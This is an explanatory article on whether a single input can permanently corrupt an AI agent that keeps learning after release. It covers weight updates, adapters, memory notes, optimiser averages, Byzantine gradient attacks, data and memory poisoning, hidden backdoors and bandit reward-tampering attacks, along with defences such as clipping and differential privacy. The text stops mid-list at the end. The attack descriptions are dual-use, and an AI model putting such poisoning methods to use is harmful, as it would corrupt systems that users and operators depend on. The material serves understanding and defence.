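# Can a single input permanently corrupt a learning agent that keeps training online?

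## Where a learning agent stores what it learns, and what counts as permanent

Most AI systems stop learning when their developer releases them. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model produces useful outputs. The developer then freezes the weights and serves the same model to everyone. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, explains that a user who praises or corrects a chatbot does not change its weights.

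A learning agent is an AI system that takes actions and whose later behaviour depends on what it has encountered since release. Some learning agents update their weights from data that arrives during use, which is called online training. Others leave their weights unchanged and write notes to a memory that they reread in later sessions. People build learning agents so that they improve with experience, so an agent that has worked in a company for a year should know it better than it did on its first day. But the mechanisms that retain useful lessons also retain bad ones. How much harm one bad input can do, and for how long, depends largely on where the agent stores what it learns.

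*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, lets an agent store what it learns in the model's weights, in whatever the software around the model saves between tasks, or in both. Anyone tracing damage also needs to check the running averages inside the optimiser (the program that computes the updates) and the log of data awaiting training, because training stores information there too.

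### Weights and adapters

Training goes in small steps. At each step the system takes some examples, measures how wrong the model's outputs are on them (the loss), and applies a rule:

w(t+1) = w(t) − step size × gradient

Here t counts the updates, w(t) is the list of all the weights after t updates, and w(t+1) is the list after one more. The gradient is a list of the same length that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The minus sign means that each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, or learning rate, is a small positive number that scales the move. A weight of 2.00 with a gradient of 3 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 1.97.

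Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a change stays in the weights until later updates happen to undo it. The gradient comes only from the current examples. If those examples don't exercise an older skill, nothing in the update rule protects the weights that skill depends on.

The result can be catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first reported it in 1989, in a small network that learned one set of addition facts and lost them while learning the next. The problem also affects systems other than chatbots. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. A model that predicts maintenance needs there has to learn each new configuration and stay accurate on the old ones still in production.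 The machines generate too much data for the company to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods, which try to limit forgetting, cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to alternatives such as plain fine-tuning (further training on the new data alone).

Many systems keep the main model's weights fixed and train an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the model keeps a big table of weights W and computes with W + B×A, where B and A are two thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is eight columns wide and A is eight rows high, together they hold only 65,536. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and the comparison also works for repair. Removing the adapter leaves the original model intact, as peeling off the note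 leaves the printed recipe, but it also removes everything else that adapter learned.

### Saved text

With persistent memory, the agent instead saves what it learns as text in a file or database, such as a note that a customer prefers email. In a later session, the software adds the note to the model's input, and the model computes its answer with the same weights as before. Anyone with access can find, read and delete the note. Deleting it restores the earlier state, unless the agent has already acted on the note or written other notes based on it.

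A weight update stores what the agent learned as slight changes to thousands or billions of numbers, each of which also serves other purposes, so there is no single line to delete. Even an operator who had recorded those changes could not undo the learning simply by subtracting them later, because every subsequent update started from weights that already included them.

On the other hand, a false note stored as text stays just as false and legible even if nobody reads it for six months. A bad change to the weights may well fade as training continues, because the agent forgets bad lessons as well as good ones. So we would expect damage in text to last longer but be easy to remove, and damage in weights to fade more often but be much harder to remove when it persists, though there are exceptions to both.

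Text can also be copied from one agent to another. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights learned through accumulated stores, and those stores were still useful when a different model used them. An organisation can therefore give one agent's experience to all its others, and any false entry would presumably be copied too.

### The optimiser's averages and the training log

Most training software updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients, which smooths out noise. The widely used Adam optimiser also averages the squared gradients to set each weight's step size separately. An unusual example therefore affects its own update and a number of later ones, even if the system has already deleted the example. Its influence on the averages fades by design, but is easy to overlook in a repair. If someone restores the old weights but keeps the current averages,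 the bad example can still affect later updates.

The log holds interactions that have not yet changed any weight. *CLaaS* (continual learning as a service; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with such a log. Its server stores each interaction in a buffer with a score. Once the buffer holds enough interactions, a parallel process draws random batches from it, updates an adapter and loads the new version into the running server. The buffer drops its oldest entries when it is full, and drops any entry after a set number of updates. The update rule has a plus sign where the one above has a minus, because it maximises a reward, whereas ordinary training minimises an error.

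With one of the training methods, performance improved as this limit rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. If an operator deletes an entry before it is first drawn for training, it never affects the weights. Deleting it later doesn't undo the updates already made with it.

The experiment tested whether CLaaS could make an agent harder to mislead. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to follow a set of rules while another model wrote messages designed to make it break them. Over 100 scenarios, the best version of CLaaS had a success rate of 75.2%, compared with 27.2% for the model without any adaptation and 24.1% for one that only carried earlier examples in its prompt. So online training can make an agent harder to mislead as well as corrupt it. But an automatic checker scored every conversation in this test, and many agents in ordinary use don't have one.

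A lesson can also move from one store to another. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) deliberately trains lessons written as text into a model's weights. The model first plays Frozen Lake or Sokoban, two grid puzzles whose rules it has to discover from text feedback. It then reads the transcripts one at a time, with its earlier lessons in view, and adds new lessons to the end of the list. During training, a frozen copy of the model gets the lessons in its prompt and the model being trained does not. Each update narrows the gap between the two models' probabilities for the next word. After 20 or 100 updates, depending on the setup, the trained model behaves roughly as if the lessons were in its prompt, and it then collects more transcripts.

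The small Qwen models in the study improved with each round. The method needs no correct answers to learn from, which is much of its appeal, but this also means there is no answer key to catch a false lesson before it changes the weights. Once the model has learned a lesson, deleting the text it came from does not remove it from the weights.

### What counts as a single input

In the strict sense, a single input is one item that the agent receives once, such as a message, a web page or a sensor reading. People also use the phrase for one item that a system trains on repeatedly, or for one source that sends many items. The claim that one input corrupted an agent is far stronger in the strict sense than in the other two.

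An online system can train many times on an item it receives only once. In CLaaS, a single conversation can shape several updates before it leaves the buffer. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at MIT that multiplies an input in another way. Given a passage, the model writes its own training material about it, mostly implications and restatements, and then trains an adapter on that material.

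Zweiger and colleagues tested how much the model retained by asking questions about a passage without showing it. Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, answered 32.7% correctly before any training. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%, and rewarding the model for writing more useful ones raised it to 47.0%. The passages were harmless and the questions tested recall, so these figures do not measure damage. They do suggest that an ordinary text can have very little effect on the weights, and that the effect can be much larger when a system rewrites what it reads. When the researchers trained the model on passages one after another, with an update for each, scores on the earlier passages fell gradually but did not collapse.

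### Momentary, permanent and irreversible damage

Momentary damage ends with the session or fades as ordinary inputs follow. Permanent damage persists under normal operation until someone intervenes. A wrong phone number in an address book is permanent in this sense, even though it is easy to correct, because it stays wrong until someone changes it. Damage is irreversible when no available intervention can undo it, as when the only print of a photograph burns.

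Whether permanent damage can be reversed may depend more on what the operator kept than on the input. The operator can restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and training state) from before the bad input, or retrain the agent on clean data. An operator with too much sensor data to store, as in the Bosch factories, may have to rely on checkpoints. If those are missing or already contain the damage, there may be no good state to restore.

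Forgetting can happen without an attacker, but other damage is deliberate. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns, and memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content saved in an agent's persistent memory. Poisoning can install a backdoor, which is trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a request. An operator who tests the model without the trigger sees nothing wrong, so a backdoor can be permanent simply because nobody knows it is there.

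### Which systems learn after release

As of late 2026, developers serve most frontier models, the most capable ones available, with fixed weights and a text memory. When Claude seems to remember a user, for instance, it is consulting stored notes. There are good reasons to keep the weights fixed. Transformer points out that if a model updated on every piece of user feedback, hostile users could easily teach it to be racist, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. At Davos in early 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that safety tests done before release may no longer hold for a model that has kept learning since.

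Companies are trying it anyway. The coding tool Cursor has trained its model on live use. The startup Engram came out of stealth in June 2026 with $98 million in funding, according to Quartz (2026), and has early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, describe giving each team a separate model that learns from the team's documents and conversations, largely through adapters. They expect some knowledge to stay outside the weights, and Biderman concedes that constantly changing facts are hard to imprint in them.

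Another startup, Trajectory, helps companies train their AI products on real user interactions, according to MediaPost's launch report, *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop*. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, a Trajectory co-founder says the first step is to log the interactions that companies now throw away.

Companies' descriptions do not always make clear which store their products change. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning from use, including products that update a memory or the agent's instructions as well as those that update weights. Noeri, whose published vision Choi wrote with Carlos Guestrin, announced $110 million in funding in November 2026. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* promises specialised AIs that "keep learning from real work"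 and refine their own skills and tools, which could mean new weights, new text or both.

A report that one input corrupted a learning agent can therefore mean very different things. To interpret it, readers need to know how many inputs it took, counting repeats and everything from the same source, and whether the damage was in the weights or an adapter, the optimiser's averages, the log, or saved text. They also need to know how long the damage lasted under normal operation and what, if anything, removed it.

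## One extreme value in a running average and in gradient descent

A running average is about the simplest thing that learns from a stream of data. It stores a single number, and each new value changes that number a little. Optimisers keep these averages, and so does a lot of software that monitors sensors or sales figures for anything unusual. Because there is only one number to track, it is possible to calculate exactly how much damage a bad input does and how long the damage lasts. Gradient descent, the rule that updates a model's weights, is harder to analyse, but much of the same arithmetic applies.

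### One outlier in an average

Suppose a sensor reads 0 every time except once, when a fault makes it report 1,000. If the fault comes at the 100th reading, the plain average of all readings so far jumps from 0 to 10. The 1,000 never leaves the sum, but the number of readings keeps growing, so by the 10,000th reading the average is down to 0.1.

An exponential average gives more weight to recent readings. With a decay of 0.99, the rule is

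new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × new reading

The faulty reading again adds 10. Every later reading multiplies what remains of it by 0.99, which halves it about every 69 readings.

One extreme value barely changes the median, which is the middle value once the readings are in order. The median of 99 zeros and one 1,000 is 0, and it would still be 0 if the sensor had reported a billion instead. When ordinary readings vary, one outlier can shift the median only as far as a neighbouring ordinary reading. The drawback is that the software has to store a list of readings, whereas an average needs only one or two numbers.

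| | Just after the fault | 100 readings later | 500 readings later | 9,900 readings later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Exponential average | 10 | 3.7 | 0.07 | practically 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either average, if the faulty reading is NaN | NaN | NaN | NaN | NaN |

NaN, short for "not a number", is the value a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result, such as 0 divided by 0. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. Once a NaN enters the average, every later average is NaN too, because each update adds the next reading to 0.99 × NaN. A single input can therefore do permanent damage in the strict sense, but someone can easily repair it by resetting the average, and a check that rejects invalid readings prevents it.

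Whether an average over the last 100 readings recovers from a NaN depends on how the software calculates it. If the software recalculates the average from the list each time, it recovers after 100 more readings. Many programs save computation by adding the newest reading to a stored sum and subtracting the oldest, and then the NaN stays because NaN minus NaN is still NaN.

The Adam optimiser also keeps exponential averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, with default decays of 0.9 and 0.999. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each step. If a weight's gradient is usually 1 and an outlier produces one of 1,000, both averages rise, and the weight moves only about as far as 32 ordinary steps would take it. Plain gradient descent would have moved it as far as 1,000 ordinary steps. But Adam's squared average then stays high, so the next ordinary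 steps are about a thirtieth of their usual size. Almost 7,000 steps later, the outlier still makes up half of that average. The damage is momentary, but the weight learns unusually slowly from other examples for thousands of steps.

### One bad contributor to an average of gradients

Large training runs usually split the work among many machines, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its share of the data, and a central server averages the gradients and updates the weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single worker that can send any numbers in place of its gradient, whether through a fault or on purpose, can make the server apply any update. This holds for the plain average and for every other linear combination, meaning any rule that multiplies each worker's gradient by a fixed non-zero number and adds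 up the results.

The proof takes one line. Call the workers' gradients V₁ to Vₙ, the fixed multipliers λ₁ to λₙ, and the update the bad worker wants U. The bad worker sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server adds everything up, the honest contributions cancel, leaving U, the result the attacker wants. For example, if nine of ten workers report a gradient of 1 for some weight, an attacker who controls the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5.

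The bad worker can hit a target exactly only if it knows what the others sent. Even if it doesn't, it can send a number large enough to outweigh theirs. Adding more honest workers doesn't help, because the bad worker can send a larger number.

Still, the theorem is about a worker that can send any numbers, and someone who only sends a message to a learning agent has much less power. The message affects the weights through the loss, so it can produce only the gradients that the model and the loss allow. One submission also controls only one update. To keep the model from ever learning properly, the worker would have to send bad gradients every round, so the attack requires many inputs from one source.

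A server can protect itself by using a nonlinear rule such as the median, which always lies between two honest values if fewer than half the values are bad. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum that extends this idea to long lists of numbers. Krum measures the distance from each worker's gradient to its nearest neighbours and uses the gradient whose neighbours are closest. It needs at least five workers to tolerate a bad one, and the honest gradients have to agree fairly well.

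### What happens after one bad step

Suppose one bad update moves the weights away from good values, and every later input is clean. Whether the weights return depends on the shape of the loss. Three losses simple enough to work through by hand show the main possibilities. Each example uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

Suppose the loss is the bowl-shaped function w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. Its gradient is w, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces w with w − 0.1w, or 0.9w. If a bad input pushes w to 10, the error shrinks to 9, then 8.1, and after 50 steps it is about 0.05. The error shrinks at the same rate as in an exponential average with a decay of 0.9.

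Recovery depends on later steps being large enough. If the step size drops to 0.01 just after the bad input, each step removes only 1% of the error, and after 50 steps the error is still about 6. Many training schedules shrink the step size over time. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) attacked simple classifiers that learned from a stream and found that those whose step size shrank quickly were easier to damage. But their attacker could alter many examples, so the result does not show what a single altered example can do.

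Now suppose the loss has a flat direction, meaning that it depends on one weight but not on another. The gradient for the second weight is 0, so if a bad input pushes that weight from 0 to 5, it stays at 5. This does no harm on the current data, where the weight has no effect, but it becomes a problem if the agent is later given a task that uses the weight.

Many systems also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would slowly bring the 5 back to 0. But if the correct value had been 3, weight decay would still take the weight to 0, so it removes the corrupted value without restoring the correct one.

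The double-well loss (w² − 1)²/4 has minima at w = 1 and w = −1, separated by a ridge at 0. Its gradient is w³ − w. If a bad input moves the model from 1 to 0.5, clean training returns it to 1. If the input moves it past the ridge to −0.5, clean training moves it toward −1. It reaches about −0.85 after ten steps and −0.98 after twenty, and ordinary training then keeps it near −1 permanently, even if the bad input is never repeated.

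A much bigger push makes the weight diverge. At w = −10 the gradient is −990, so the next step overshoots to 89, and the one after that to about −70,000. Within five steps the calculation exceeds the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can hold, and the weight becomes NaN. All five steps use clean data. Partly for this reason, engineers who train large models watch for sudden jumps in the loss and often restart from a checkpoint when they see one.

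In the double well, the loss is as low at −1 as at 1, so the weight has changed permanently but the model is no worse by this measure. The change would count as damage only if the valley at −1 were shallower, or if the model there did worse at something the loss doesn't measure.

### Guarantees, and where they stop

Real models have too many weights to plot the loss, but theorists can still prove a limit on one example's effect if they assume something about the shape of the loss. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) considered two copies of a model, each trained on n examples in the same random order, with only one example different, and asked how far apart the copies could end up.

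They had to assume that no example's gradient is longer than some number L, and that the gradient changes by at most β for each unit the weights move. They also assumed that the loss is convex, which means it curves upward or runs straight, so it has no separate valleys. In the strongly convex case, the loss curves upward by at least γ everywhere, as the bowl does, and the training procedure keeps the weights inside a bounded region.

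Training on the differing example once, with step size α, puts the copies at most 2αL apart. If the loss is convex and α is no more than 2/β, later steps on shared examples never widen the gap. If the loss is strongly convex and α is no more than 1/β, each later step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − αγ. For the bowl, γ = 1 and the step size is 0.1, which gives the factor of 0.9. If the loss is not convex, the only guarantee is that each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 + αβ, so the gap may grow.

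Adding up these effects over a whole training run gives limits on how much the two copies' losses can differ, on average over the random order, for any test example:

- convex: (2L²/n) × the sum of all the step sizes
- strongly convex, constant step size: 2L²/(γn)

With 10,000 examples, L = 1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the convex limit is 0.02. Training ten times as long raises it to 0.2. If γ is 0.1, the strongly convex limit is 0.002 for any number of steps.

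These limits are reassuring about ordinary examples, but they assume that no example is extreme. An input that produces a gradient of 1,000 raises L to 1,000, which raises the convex limit from 0.02 to 20,000, too large to be useful. The limits also average over a random order, while an agent in use gets its inputs in whatever order they arrive or an attacker chooses.

When the loss is not convex, a single example can decide the outcome even if it is not extreme. In *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017) built a model with one weight w that predicts (wx)² + wx from an input x. Half of its ordinary training examples pull the weight one way and half the other, so the average loss has two valleys of different depths, with a ridge near w = 0.598. They then added one more example that tilts the loss at the ridge slightly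 to the left or right.

If training starts close enough to the ridge and uses the whole dataset at every step, that one example determines which valley the model ends up in. For some test input, the two resulting models differ in loss by at least 1/2, however large the dataset size n is. But a larger dataset reduces the example's influence on each step, so training has to start nearer the ridge for this to happen.

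The problem nearly disappears when the model trains on one randomly chosen example at a time. The first example is almost always an ordinary one, and with the large step size used in the proof, it moves the weight well away from the ridge. Both copies then go to the same valley, and the expected difference between them is proportional to 1/n. But the first example still decides the valley, and the odd one rarely matters only because it rarely comes first. This doesn't protect an online learner that happens to be on a ridge when a bad input arrives.

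A similar thing happens in k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into k groups. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) set it to find two groups in data with three clusters, so it had to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. One outlier in the starting data determined which neighbour, and the grouping did not change back when the researchers added more data. From the result alone, they could tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been there. They designed the data to produce this effect, so the example proves that a lasting effect is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

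### What real networks retain

Jagielski and colleagues ran their main experiments on neural networks and mostly found the opposite. They inserted unusual examples into training, continued on ordinary data, and checked at intervals whether they could still detect that the model had seen the unusual examples. For an image classifier, they tried to guess which of two models had trained on them. Their accuracy took about 20,000 further steps to fall below 70% (chance is 50%) when they had inserted the examples ten times, but at most 200 steps when they had inserted them once.

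The same was true of speech and text. A speech recogniser trained on random phrases, each repeated 20 times, lost most of its memory of them within 10,000 steps, by which point they were on average 330 times harder to guess. A small language model was back to chance within 10,000 steps, for every number of repeats the researchers tried. How long a trace lasted depended most on how often the example was repeated and how hard it was to learn. Traces of examples that came just before a tenfold cut in the step size also lasted longer, as expected from the bowl.

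During fine-tuning, models quickly forget noisy examples but remember atypical ones for longer, according to work by Maini and colleagues cited in the 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning*. A model may therefore forget a mislabelled picture of something ordinary sooner than a correctly labelled picture of something rare.

"Forgetting" here means that an outsider can no longer detect the example, though it may still have an effect. In another test, the researchers trained a small image classifier on data in a fixed order and gave the imagined attacker the full dataset and the order. By repeating the training with and without the example, the attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether it had been used, even after 95 more passes through the data. The example had changed the weights, and they never became exactly what they would have been without it. Normally, random differences in the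 order of the data hide a change that small.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied how far such small changes can spread. They made two identical copies of a small image classifier, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Altering a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies finish in different valleys. The researchers checked this by moving in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other, and the loss rose on the way. A tiny extra training step had the same effect as altering a weight.

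This sensitivity fades quickly. The same alterations had much less effect when they came just 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large ones made a difference. Networks that had already been trained on another task were far more stable, which is reassuring because learning agents nearly always start from a trained model. But some language models were more sensitive during fine-tuning the longer their original training had lasted.

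In all these runs the altered networks performed about as well as the others, averaging 88% to 90% accuracy on new images in every setting. An input can evidently give a network quite different weights without making it any worse. In earlier experiments on several networks, Hardt and colleagues swapped one training example and the weights also diverged, faster if the swap came at the first step.

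Almost any input changes an agent's weights, so a difference in weights is poor evidence that an input corrupted the agent. A better test compares the agent's behaviour with that of a copy that received an ordinary input at the same moment. Average accuracy isn't enough for this comparison, because two networks with the same score can disagree on individual images, and an attacker may care about only one image.

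### Limiting what one example can do

The most direct protection is per-example clipping, which scales down any example's gradient that exceeds a chosen maximum length before averaging. Suppose that in a batch of 100 examples, 99 have gradients of length 1 and one has a gradient of length 1,000. Without clipping, the outlier adds 10 to the average. With a maximum of 1, it adds 0.01, the same as any other example.

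Clipping the average gradient of the whole batch is common and takes less computation, but it protects much less. Suppose the gradients of the 99 ordinary examples all point in one direction and the outlier's points at right angles to it. The average then has a length of 0.99 in the ordinary direction and 10 in the outlier's. Scaling it down to a total length of 1 makes the step a normal size but leaves about 0.1 in the ordinary direction and 0.995 in the outlier's, so the step still points almost entirely in the outlier's direction.

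In Hardt and colleagues' terms, clipping sets L, so it restores the assumption that an extreme input would break. It can also stop one input from pushing a model over a ridge. In the double well, with a step size of 0.01 and a maximum gradient of 1, each use of an example moves the weight by at most 0.01. Moving the weight from 1 to the ridge at 0 would take at least 100 uses, and more if clean examples came in between. But one input could supply all those uses if the system repeatedly drew it from its log or wrote many variations on it.

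Clipping does not stop a NaN, which needs a separate check. The software normally shrinks a gradient only if its length is greater than the maximum, and any such comparison with a NaN is false, so the gradient goes through unchanged. Limiting the inputs also helps. The classifiers that Wang and Chaudhuri attacked forced every example into a fixed range, which ruled out sending one enormous value, but the attacks still worked by using several altered examples that each looked reasonable.

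Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records are in a dataset, by adding enough randomness that the result barely depends on any one record. Formally, a training method is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one item and any set of possible models,

probability of getting one of those models with the first dataset ≤ e^ε × the same probability with the second

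The smaller ε is, the less one item can matter. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, pointed out that this also limits poisoning by any method. If we measure damage as a nonnegative number, one poisoned item can multiply the expected damage by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that is an increase of about 10%.

The guarantee weakens quickly with more poisoned items, because each one multiplies the limit on expected damage by e^ε. When ε = 0.1, the limit grows by a factor of 2.7 with ten items and 148 with fifty. An attacker needs at least (ln 2)/ε items to double the expected damage, which is seven when ε = 0.1. When ε = 1, a single item could be enough. Ma and colleagues also tested attacks on two kinds of private learner. The attacks worked when they could alter enough items, but did less damage than the theory permits.

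The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to clip each example's gradient and add random noise to the sum. This method satisfies a slightly looser definition, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, so its protection against poisoning is correspondingly weaker.

Differential privacy also limits the effect of useful inputs. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting some fact right, and a user corrects it once. If the agent learns only through its weights, under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, that correction can raise the chance to at most about 5.5%. A company that wants its agent to learn more from one good correction has to let every single input have a larger effect, including bad ones.

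## An agent that stops trying an option after one bad result

The effect of an outlier in an average or a bad gradient step often fades as more good data arrives. But many learning agents choose which data they get. For example, an agent that buys parts for a factory learns how reliable a supplier is only by ordering from it. If the first order arrives late and the agent never orders there again, it never gets the evidence that would correct its impression, even if that supplier is usually the best one. A single late delivery can therefore do permanent damage, without an attacker or an extreme value.

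### Two options

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise the reward is 0. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far.

With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A gives a reward of 0 on its first try and B gives 1. A's average is then 0. B's average drifts down toward 0.5 but can never reach 0, because it includes that first 1. The agent therefore never tries A again and loses 0.1 per step on average, or about 100,000 over a million steps. By then its estimate of B is almost perfect, but it is still estimating A from a single try.

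In another 30% of cases, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and the agent immediately settles on A. In the remaining 50%, the two options start tied, and the agent can still get stuck on B later.

All the damage is in A's record, which holds an average of 0 and a count of one try. An operator could repair it by deleting the record or forcing the agent to try A a few more times, but neither happens in normal operation. The operator may not notice the problem, because the agent earns a steady 0.5 per step and nobody has seen what A would have earned.

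### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but won't jump on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses this image to explain why people and organisations avoid risk and resist change. It shows that learning from experience is enough to produce this behaviour, which is usually attributed to temperament and culture. A learner that repeats whatever has worked will correct an overestimate, because it keeps using the option and sees the disappointing results, but it won't correct an underestimate, because it stops trying the option. This creates a bias against new options and against risky ones, whose results vary more and so are more likely to start badly.

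Slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias. An agent that gradually forgot old results would eventually try A again. But Denrell and March point out that such an agent also stays longer with options that really are bad.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that never fully abandon an option but try it less often when they think it is worse. Suppose half of all visits to a restaurant are good. People go ten more times if their first visit is good, but only once more if it is bad. On average, 55% of the first group's visits are good, compared with 25% of the second group's. The average estimate across both groups is therefore about 40%, even though everyone remembers every visit correctly.

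Experiments on people give mixed evidence about how strong the effect is. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) reports an experiment in which 42 students in Kyoto chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times and saw only the payoff of the button they clicked. One button always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so it was worth 3.2 on average. The students chose the better button 48% of the time. In earlier experiments with the same payoffs, participants chose it 63% of the time, which had led researchers to think the effect was weak.

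When the better button instead paid 32 points with probability 0.1, the students chose it only 22% of the time, and eight of them clicked it three times or fewer. Two clicks in a row pay nothing 81% of the time, which could be enough to make someone stop choosing the button permanently. But people also tend to give too little weight to rare wins, and Fujikawa attributes the 22% to both causes. Experimenters can remove the hot stove effect by also showing people what the other button would have paid. An agent that got this information would correct its estimate of A without ever choosing it, but most agents can't see what would have happened if they had acted differently.

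Even an agent that plans perfectly may stop learning too early. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who can charge one of a few prices and doesn't know how well each will sell. He found that a seller following an optimal policy may never learn which price is best. Economists call this incomplete learning.

The seller stops testing other prices because it values future profits less than present ones. Suppose each week's profit counts for 95% as much as the previous week's. An extra $10 a week for ever is then worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = $200 today. If the seller expects to lose more than $200 while testing another price, not testing it is the right decision given what the seller knows, even if that price would have earned it more for ever.

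### What it costs to keep trying

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Its regret is how much more reward it would have earned by always choosing the best option.

The simplest fix is to choose at random occasionally. An ε-greedy agent picks a random option with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest average. With ε = 0.1, an agent stuck on B tries A about once every 20 steps. A's average usually overtakes B's within ten more tries, so the agent recovers in about 200 steps or fewer.

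The agent keeps making random choices after it has recovered, and half of them are B. It therefore loses 0.005 per step, a twentieth of what the stuck agent loses. With ε = 0.01 the loss falls to 0.0005 per step, but the agent then takes about 2,000 steps to try A ten more times.

Many algorithms explore less and less over time, so that the total reward lost to exploration grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This can make recovery extremely slow. If the chance of a random choice at step t is 1/t, the agent needs more than a billion steps, on average, to try A at random ten times.

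Another popular algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to the average of any option it has tried only a few times. In the version that Jun, Ma and colleagues analysed in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), the agent takes the option with the highest value of

average + 3σ × √(ln t / n)

where t is the current step, n is the number of times the agent has tried that option, and σ describes how noisy the payoffs are. If the agent neglects an option, n stays the same while t grows, so the bonus rises until the agent tries the option again. With σ = 0.5, which is high enough for any payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent in the example tries A again by the sixth step, however well B has paid.

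### Deliberate corruption

An agent rarely returns to an option that looks bad, and an attacker can exploit this. Jun and colleagues assumed an attacker that sees which option the agent chose and the resulting reward, and can change the reward by any amount before the agent receives it. The attacker wants the agent to choose one specific inferior option nearly all the time.

The attacker lowers the payoffs of the other options. Once they look bad, the agent seldom tries them, so the attacker seldom has to tamper. Raising the payoffs of the inferior option would also work, but the attacker would have to do it at almost every step. Jun and colleagues proved that, against both ε-greedy and UCB, the total tampering needed grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. For ε-greedy, this assumes that random choices become rarer over time.

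In a simulation with two options, an ε-greedy agent under attack chose the worse one 9,994 times in 10,000, compared with 6 times without the attack. A UCB agent under attack chose the worse option in all but two of ten million steps, compared with 156 steps without the attack. The attacker didn't alter the payoff from the first try of each option, so it could have altered only one payoff in the UCB run. This is very close to a single input causing permanent damage in the strict sense.

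The further the attacker can lower a payoff, the longer the damage lasts. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the agent has tried the better option twice. If that option's average is 0.5 below the other's, UCB's bonus brings the agent back to it after about 550 steps. If the gap is 1, the agent takes more than 4 billion steps to return. Many real systems limit payoffs to a fixed range, such as one to five stars, and Jun and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover this case.

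*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proved a lower bound on the tampering needed to mislead UCB and described an attack that needs little more than that minimum. The paper suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly at random, such as ε-greedy.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, looked for algorithms that lose little when the tampering is small. They assumed that payoffs always stay between 0 and 1, and that the attacker knows the probabilities of the agent's next choice but not the choice itself. They defined the total corruption, C, as the sum of the largest changes to any option's payoff at each step, so one altered step adds at most 1 to C.

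A standard algorithm called active arm elimination tries every option in turn and permanently drops any whose results are clearly worse than another's. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an attacker who corrupts the early steps can make it drop the best option, and it never recovers. The number of steps the attacker must corrupt grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

Their solution runs several copies of this algorithm, each used about half as often as the one before. A copy that the agent uses on one step in 64 receives only about 1/64 of the corruption. The rarely used copies learn more slowly but more reliably, so when one of them drops an option, all the faster copies drop it too.

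Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the loss further. With K options, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits on regret are

- Lykouris and colleagues: K × C × the sum of 1/gap
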